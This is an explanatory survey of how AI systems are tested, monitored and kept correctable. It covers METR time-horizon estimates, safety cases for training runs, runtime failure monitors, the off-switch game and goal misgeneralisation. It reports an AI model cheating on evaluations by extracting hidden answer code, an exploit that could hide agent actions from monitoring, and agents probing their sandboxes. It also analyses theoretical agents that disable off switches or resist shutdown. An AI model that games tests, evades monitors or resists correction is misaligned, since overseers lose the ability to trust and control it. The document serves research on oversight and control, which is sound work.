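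In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks. Only 31 of these would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs, which allows for the similarity between runs of the same task. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. With the old suite, which had only 14 long tasks, the upper limit was 1,268 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% between the two suites, from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because of the change of tasks and random variation between runs.

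A capable model fails few of the tasks, so it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR now warns that this suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks. Even if a model succeeded on all 228 tasks, and the tasks were independent and equally hard, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1.3%, by the rule of three.

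The scoring rule can matter more than the sampling error. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
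| As success | Over 270 hours | — |

The interval in the first row doesn't include either of the other estimates, because resampling can't account for disagreement about what counts as success. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

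METR took some reassurance from the model's obvious misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A clean record only puts an upper limit on the rate of failures that the tester can detect. If a monitor catches half of all failures, the upper limit on the overall failure rate after n clean episodes is 6/n instead of 3/n, and if it catches none, the record is no evidence of safety.

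### Safety cases for training runs

Since no feasible number of episodes can establish a very low failure rate, developers have to combine tests with other evidence. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems use such arguments for decisions about development as well as deployment.

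OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

Under the proposal, developers should provide evidence about the training process, the sandbox that contains the model, and the monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should review their training data, by hand and with AI agents, so that training doesn't reward cheating. They should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. They should use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents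 do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI would review the argument. Someone from another team writes a dissent that identifies flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. Senior leaders then review the argument, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all affected runs.

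Combining safeguards can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if they fail independently. Suppose a sandbox fails to stop 1% of escape attempts and a monitor misses 1%. If the failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. About 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure would support the two 1% limits, whereas supporting the 1-in-10,000 limit by testing the combination directly would take about 30,000. But if a single flaw disables both safeguards in 0.5% of attempts, the combined failure rate is at least 50 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

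Shared flaws are a realistic concern. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Teams of OpenAI's AI agents also found previously unknown flaws when they tried to break out of their sandboxes. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October.

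By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the September guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would give testers more data, because if safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts, counting every attempt gives a hundred times as many incidents as counting only the successful ones.

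OpenAI has also asked outsiders to test some of its claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes four that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims about tests and internal use depend on the claim about detection, because finding no subversion is evidence only to the extent that someone would have noticed it. Developers can measure how often a monitor detects kinds of misbehaviour they already know about, but that rate may not hold for kinds they have never seen.

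## Can a deployed policy tell when to stop or ask for help?

Testing can't rule out every rare failure, so operators also try to catch failures as they develop during operation. At each step, a runtime monitor computes a score that should be high when the policy is likely to fail. If the score is below a threshold, the policy acts. Otherwise, it asks a question, hands control to a person or a stronger model, or stops. In *SAFE* (2025), for example, a detector monitors a robot that follows written instructions. When the detector's failure score exceeds the threshold, the robot abandons the task or a person takes over.

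The score might be the disagreement within an ensemble, a function of the probabilities a language model assigns to its tokens, or the confidence the model states in words. An agent can also decline a task before starting, as the door-opening agents did using value uncertainty, but some problems appear only during the task.

### What the threshold has to weigh

The simplest rule compares the risk of acting with the operator time that asking would take. Suppose a question takes one minute of an operator's time, a collision is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of that time, and the operator always knows the right action. The robot should then ask whenever its chance of a collision exceeds 0.1%.

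Real operators make mistakes too. If the chance of a collision is 4% when the robot decides and 5% when a tired operator does, asking raises the risk, even though 4% is far above the threshold. The robot should ask only if its expected loss exceeds the operator's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

A policy also needs to ask for help early enough for the help to work. Suppose a robot is carrying a tray of glasses up a ramp. At the foot of the ramp, it has a 20% chance of dropping the tray, and an operator could reduce this to 2%. Halfway up, the tray starts to slide, and the chance of dropping it rises to 90%, which an operator could reduce only to 88%. If the robot asks for help only when the risk exceeds 50%, it asks after the tray has started to slide, when an operator can reduce the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 18.

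Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with experiments of its own, argue that the decision should depend on the intervention advantage:

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \text{do}(i),h_t\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid \text{continue},h_t\big]$$

Here h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, i is an intervention such as asking or stopping, and U is the utility of the outcome. If an intact tray is worth 1 and a dropped one 0, the advantage of asking is 0.18 at the foot of the ramp and 0.02 halfway up. Two situations with the same risk can also differ in how much can still be undone. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't take back an email it sent to the wrong person. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when a robot is halfway across a road.

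In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of intervening in 1,864 runs of language-model agents on three benchmarks. They reran each one many times, intervening once per rerun. At every step before the last, they tried four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, an action written by a stronger model, and advice drawn from past failures. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

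On a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps, uncertainty scores partly predicted which runs would fail. A classifier that combined 14 of these scores ranked a failed run above a successful one up to 73% of the time. But the scores did little to predict where help would be useful. When the advice was drawn from past failures, ranking the steps of a failed run by the best single score gave a median correlation of only 0.15 with the measured benefit of advice at each step. For one of the two agents, that same score was among the weakest at detecting failed runs.

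Help also caused some runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. One agent completed 69% of its tasks unaided. Intervening at a random step in the runs that would have succeeded lowered their success rate by up to 14 percentage points, depending on the kind of help. If an operator gave the most harmful kind in every run, the success rate of the runs that would have failed would need to rise by about 31 points to keep the overall rate at 69%.

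Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict the benefit of intervening, and set its threshold to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. The monitor raised scores by an average of 7.8 points across 12 settings, with gains ranging from 1 to 26 points. The largest gain came from a version that examines a finished run and rolls it back to an earlier step, which isn't possible after an irreversible action. Collecting the training data also requires tasks that researchers can replay from any step.

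### Ten steps at 90%

A monitor can be calibrated on each step and still misjudge the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, gets each one right 90% of the time, and always reports 90% confidence. Its confidence in each step is calibrated, but if the task requires all ten steps to be right, the chance of success also depends on how the errors are distributed across runs.

| Distribution of errors | Chance that all ten steps are right |
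|---|---|
| Errors coincide: one run in ten gets every step wrong | 0.90 |
| Errors are independent | 0.35 |
| Every run has exactly one error, equally likely at any step | 0 |

The chance that every step is right is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all earlier steps were right. In the last row these chances are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to 0, because a run with nine correct steps must get the tenth wrong. Estimating them takes many runs, since only runs without an earlier error provide data about the later steps.

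Lin and colleagues measured this effect in an agent doing simulated household chores, counting a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Over 20 steps, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave a 49% chance of a run with no errors, but 62% of runs had none. Errors therefore tended to occur in the same runs, which puts this agent between the first two rows of the table.

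### Stated confidence in language-model agents

In the same study, Lin and colleagues had agents report at every step their confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, where agents answer questions by looking up articles, with a limit of six steps, and ALFWorld, where they do the household chores, with a limit of 50.

They scored the second number with a measure they call trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. It sorts the stated probabilities from all steps of all runs into ten bins. In each bin, it compares the average stated probability with the fraction that came from successful runs, then averages the differences across bins, giving fuller bins more weight. For example, if an agent states 80% at all 100 steps in a bin and 50 of those steps belong to successful runs, that bin's error is 0.3.

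In the table, the early and late gaps are the stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, measured near the start and end of the allowed steps. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Model | Benchmark | Calibration error | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
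| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's result there comes from only 13 steps. A single calibration figure for all steps can hide this problem. Correcting Qwen2.5's stated probabilities with one adjustment for all steps reduced the calibration error to 0.028 but hardly changed its overconfidence late in the task.

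They also compared stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the step number. On ALFWorld the baseline was better on every measure. It ranked steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones about 76% of the time for both models, while stated confidence did so 53% of the time for Qwen3.5 and 29% for Llama. Guessing would give 50%, so Llama's confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. The step number helps predict success because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit.

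On HotpotQA, where most runs are short, the step number is much less informative. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the baseline did, but its calibration was far worse. For Qwen2.5, the differences were too small to be conclusive.

Recalibration didn't make Llama's forecasts useful. It reduced the calibration error to less than 0.001, but only by replacing the forecasts with an essentially constant 11%, the average success rate over all steps. An operator can't use a constant forecast to identify which runs need help.

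When the ALFWorld agents made mistakes, the first one came on average between a fifth and a third of the way through the run, and their average confidence in that action was about 85%. They got back to where they had been in about 60% of these runs, but completed the task in only 8% to 10%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the steps the agents used up in recovering. A monitor that waited for confidence to fall would usually have intervened too late. These long runs used small open models, so they don't show how well current frontier models judge themselves on long tasks.

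*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) had reported similarly weak signals earlier in the year. It tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer service, using two scores computed from token probabilities as well as stated confidence. The scores ranked successful and failed runs correctly 47% to 69% of the time.

They identify four challenges. The first is choosing an uncertainty score. Many frontier models don't provide token probabilities, repeated sampling takes too much computation for long tasks, and stated confidence becomes inflated as the conversation grows. Second, some of the uncertainty comes from users and tools, and the agent's own probabilities describe their messages poorly. Third, uncertainty can fall as well as accumulate, because an agent can ask a question or check a database, and a simple average doesn't capture this. In one of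 the two customer-service domains, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. Fourth, only 4 of the 44 benchmarks they surveyed assess every turn, so researchers can seldom check whether a score rises at the right moment.

An uncertainty threshold for asking for help can become invalid when the model changes. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty measures on single answers and found that larger models produced lower uncertainty estimates. An operator who switches to a larger model and keeps the old threshold may therefore get fewer requests for help, even if the new model needs help just as often.

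### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from examples with known answers, and its guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which one the person means.

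The language model proposes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The designers collect a calibration set of N scenarios, label the correct option in each, and compute the score

$$\kappa=1-\hat f(\text{correct option})$$

where f̂ is the model's probability. For a success rate of at least 1 − ε, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q̂. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

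For example, with 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, q̂ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl gets 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, it keeps only that option and acts.

The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the ranking. Its score is therefore no higher than the 341st with probability at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever that happens the robot keeps the correct option. The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the robot asks for help more often. If the model gave every option the same probability, the robot would ask every time.

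The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the designers might have drawn an unrepresentative one. To be 99% sure of reaching 85% with the set they have, they need to aim for about 89%. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios. If 10% of scenarios involve metal in a microwave, the robot could get every one of them wrong without asking for help and still meet its target.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. They base each sequence's score on the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. With the resulting threshold, the robot keeps the correct option at every step in at least 85% of new tasks. This avoids the problem in the ten-step example because the 85% applies to whole tasks instead of single steps, and it doesn't depend on how errors are distributed.

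Longer tasks require more questions. Suppose the correct option's probability is below 0.3 at 2% of steps, independently of other steps. A cutoff of 0.3 would keep the correct option at every step in 98% of one-step tasks but only 82% of ten-step tasks. To reach 85%, the designers would have to lower the cutoff, and the robot would then keep more options and ask for help more often. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the comparison methods.

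The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, much as guarantees for agents that ask a mentor during learning depend on the mentor. It also assumes that the robot can carry out whichever option it chooses, and that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If the robot moves to a kitchen where the correct option's probability is below 0.3 in 40% of scenarios, it keeps the correct option only 60% of the time. When a wrong option is the only one left, the robot acts on it without asking. The robot can't detect this problem from its own probabilities, because no one labels the correct options during deployment.

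### Successors to KnowNo

Later work, including *CoFineLLM* (2025), has kept KnowNo's method of calibrating on the worst step. *CoFineLLM* also fine-tunes the language model to work with conformal prediction. If the planner gives correct options higher probabilities, the cutoff can be higher, and the robot needs to ask for help less often.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system samples several sequences of movements from the policy, predicts the result of each with a learned world model, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and it can also choose "none of the above". If one sequence remains after the conformal threshold is applied, the robot executes it. If several options remain, the robot asks what the person wants. If only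 "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over, and the policy trains on the corrections.

Without calibration, the vision-language model sometimes picked a sequence even when all of them were faulty. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods without calibration. The system still depends on its world model. If that model wrongly predicts that a grasp will succeed, the description will match the instruction and nothing will prompt the robot to ask for help.

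### Alarms during movement

A different kind of monitor checks for failure while the robot moves. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the scores of successful runs to set a separate threshold for each moment of a task, because scores can vary during normal operation. If new runs resemble those used for calibration, this limits how often a successful run triggers a false alarm. But it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, because the thresholds are set without using failed runs.

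*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. Its monitor has one score for unfamiliar observations and another for erratic actions. When it raised an alarm only if both scores were high, it still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than when one high score was enough. Requiring both scores also lets the policy continue in unfamiliar scenes that it can handle. The paper suggests raising an alarm on either score when a failure could endanger people, because this detects more failures, and sooner.

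Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm an operator when failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails on 1% of trips, and a monitor catches 91% of failures but also raises an alarm on 5% of good trips. In 10,000 trips, the monitor raises 91 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. An operator who gets used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested how well failure detectors work when deployment conditions differ from those used for calibration. The study added distractor objects, changed the lighting and reworded instructions, then compared the detector from *SAFE* with a version that was also trained and calibrated on such altered runs. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the fraction of alarms that are correct with the fraction of failures detected. For one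 policy on a physical robot, the original detector scored 0.41 and the new one 0.54. Predicting failure on every run would have scored 0.73, because so many runs failed.

The new detector beat that trivial rule in the other three settings, so calibrating on varied conditions does help. But designers can only calibrate on changes they have thought of, and the guarantee doesn't cover any others.

### Failures without a warning

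These monitors work best when a problem produces signs they can measure, such as two plausible readings of an instruction, an unfamiliar scene, erratic movements, or a set of plans that all visibly fail. They are much weaker when the policy makes a mistake confidently, as the ALFWorld agents usually did with their first errors. A policy that competently pursues the wrong goal may also show no uncertainty.

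Sometimes the system detects the problem but doesn't act on it. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues on which robotic agents went ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. The problem may be how the policy uses the uncertainty score rather than the score itself, in which case better calibration wouldn't help. Training a policy on its own uncertainty score may also teach it to lower the score without making fewer errors.

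Operators can protect against some confident mistakes by restricting certain actions regardless of the agent's confidence. Under capability gating, which Lin and colleagues also describe, an operator withholds whole classes of irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting files, based on how much harm they could do. The agent then needs approval for every payment, including those it is sure about. This takes more of the operator's time and works only for actions that someone has already recognized as dangerous.

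## Does uncertainty about the objective make an agent accept correction?

An operator who sees an agent pursuing the wrong goal will want to switch it off. An agent that maximises expected reward may have a reason to prevent this, because it can't earn reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the agent is unsure what the operator wants.

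In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to do what is best for the person and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

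A person who judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better.

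For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 2 on average. Waiting yields 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the person's decision depends on U. If the person switched the agent off at random half the time, regardless of U, waiting would yield only 1.

### When the person makes mistakes

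Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting yields 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This is better than acting when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is probably good, it should wait whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait only if e is below 0.01.

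A robot that understates its uncertainty stops deferring too early. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6, but the robot believes it is 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting, so it acts. Acting actually yields 2 on average, while waiting would yield 5.5. An uncertainty estimate that only ranks actions correctly can't prevent this mistake, because the robot has to compare its own chance of error with the person's.

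Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the person errs less often when more is at stake. In their model, she allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 5, she wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 45% of the time, but one worth −10 only 12% of the time.

Sometimes a robot should not defer at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on the situation.

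Extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, especially if it has many options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind obeys shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The proof therefore doesn't cover a person who requests shutdown because she has noticed something the agent hasn't.

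### A sign error

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen if they aren't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an agent tries to maximise a reward that only a person knows.)

In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50 because θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The person knows θ and can tell the robot what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The robot then takes the risky action whatever the person says, because that action appears to be worth either 2 or 54. It also ignores an instruction to shut down, because it values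 shutting down at 0.

The robot is still uncertain about θ, but this no longer gives it a reason to defer, because the risky action looks better for either value. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. The outcomes in the other 95% of cases are worth at most 2, so the average is at most −0.6, whatever the person does.

Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown commands raises the best average result to 0.9. The person asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one. But a faulty robot that can avoid the state in which the button works will do so, and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. Another remedy gives the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, but the robot will then avoid the button for any small benefit.

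Checking the robot's predictions may not reveal such errors. Carey describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly but always performs the bad action on its own turn.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the system as possible. He recommends a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the robot's actions. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, even if the robot's objective is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but does not construct one.

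### When the agent has finished learning

A different objection applies even if the software has no bugs. *updated deference* argues that an agent which defers because people know more about its objective would do even better to learn what they know and then act alone. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game.

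In the earlier example, the robot gets 5 by waiting if the person errs 10% of the time. If it could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide, it would get 6 minus any payoff lost in finding out. It would therefore prefer to disable the switch if that loss were less than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that, in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective.

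This does no harm if the robot ends up with the right objective. But its designers may have given it a wrong rule for inferring what people value from what they do. Suppose the rule is that people value whatever they click on. More data then make the robot more certain of the wrong objective, and it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change the rule. A robot that can foresee this may resist from the start, so that it can pursue the objective later.

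One proposed repair is to make the robot believe that observing people can't settle what they value. But then the robot learns nothing from a person's attempt to switch it off, so it has no reason to defer. If no observation can reduce its uncertainty, the robot averages over the possibilities. In the example the average is +2, so it acts.

Under this argument, deference remains useful while the robot still has something to learn from people. The argument applies most clearly to agents that plan far ahead. But an operator most needs the off switch when the designers' rule is wrong, and further learning doesn't correct that rule.

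### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose caution doesn't depend on uncertainty that learning will remove. The agent ranks possible world-models by their probability given its experience, then selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected models.

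At each step the agent may instead defer to a mentor. It randomly draws a pair of plausible models, one of the world and one of the mentor, and defers if the mentor would do better under them than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin. It also defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero.

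The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, imagine a world-model identical to the true one except that all rewards become zero forever once E happens. As long as E hasn't happened, both models predict the same observations, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model in its set. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

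$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model and c_E is the prior probability of the altered model divided by that of the true one. If w(μ) is 0.1 and c_E is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999.

The designers don't have to list the events they fear, as long as a program can recognise each event within the theorem's computational limits. The result could also cover an off switch: if nobody has ever disabled the switch, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do so, however much it has learned. The theorem doesn't give this protection once someone has disabled the switch, and the agent's pessimism also discourages it from causing beneficial events that have never happened before.

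Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent is too demanding to compute except with very simple sets of models. The proof also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and that the agent calculates correctly. A programming error like the one Carey describes could therefore invalidate this guarantee too.

### Two goals that fit the same data

The agents in these arguments assign explicit probabilities to different objectives or worlds. Most trained policies don't, and training may leave them with a goal that nobody chose.

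Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and went competently to the end.

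The reward function was correct throughout, so this differs from over-optimising a flawed reward model. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training data were consistent with either colour or shape being what mattered.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent's incentive to resist human override depends on the objective it actually acquires, which may not be the one its designers specified. This argument weakens any plan to make an agent defer by specifying the right objective, or the right uncertainty about it.

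An ensemble may not reveal the problem. Its members disagree only if training leads them to different goals, but Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour from different random seeds. They suggest that training favours goals that are simpler or more frequently rewarded, and the same bias would affect every member of an ensemble. If each of five networks had an independent 1% chance of learning to pursue the coin and otherwise learned to go to the end, the chance that the ensemble contained both goals would be 5%. If each goal were equally likely, it would be 94%.

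An agent's uncertainty about value can also concern a different goal from the one its policy pursues. The CoinRun agent had a separate value network, which gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the policy went straight through it in all 114 cases.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would ask for help at the right time. It could request actions from a second agent trained with the coin in varied places. Requests based on uncertainty about the next action improved the results, but significantly less than requests made at random. Most of the uncertainty-based requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin.

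They then trained a rule for when the agent should ask, using the test levels themselves. Given the raw image, the rule triggered requests on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and none without it. Given the agent's internal representation instead, it triggered requests on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin. If so, it can't be uncertain about whether the coin is its goal, and no score computed from its internal state could reveal such uncertainty.

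### Training that separates the goals

The most direct remedy is to include training situations where the two goals require different actions. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Such situations are hard to find when nobody knows what the wrong goal will be.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) automates the search for environments that expose a wrong goal. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is in the corner 99% of the time. If the return in each maze is between 0 and 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may never correct it. The paper's method instead favours mazes where the policy's regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, is highest. This policy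 has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the mouse trains on more of those mazes.

In two of the three environments, agents trained the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. The best regret-based method avoided this even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on a program that computed the best possible return exactly. With a more realistic estimate of regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests.

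The method also needs a correct reward in the rare situations that distinguish the goals. It trains the policy towards the correct goal instead of preserving uncertainty between the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as unknown in those situations and still encourage safe behaviour.

Some tests from 2026 trained policies on several rewards or intentions at once. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a distribution over reward functions. In a simple task where these functions sometimes disagreed, standard training with little encouragement to vary its actions settled on the functions with the highest weight. The new method was designed to make the policy's choice of actions reflect uncertainty about the reward. When a small language model was trained on mathematics problems with several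 noisy judges, the method was more robust than standard training or pessimistic ensembles. However, the judges all assessed the same task rather than representing conflicting goals.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a driving policy across eight intents, such as different manoeuvres in the same scene. Its score on held-out scenes peaked higher and declined less than when training used one intent per scene. In one of the single-intent versions, the training score kept rising while the held-out score fell. Training on several intents therefore reduced overfitting to the reward, but they were all ways of driving well under the same scoring system. The experiment did not test what a policy does when two objectives fit its training equally well.
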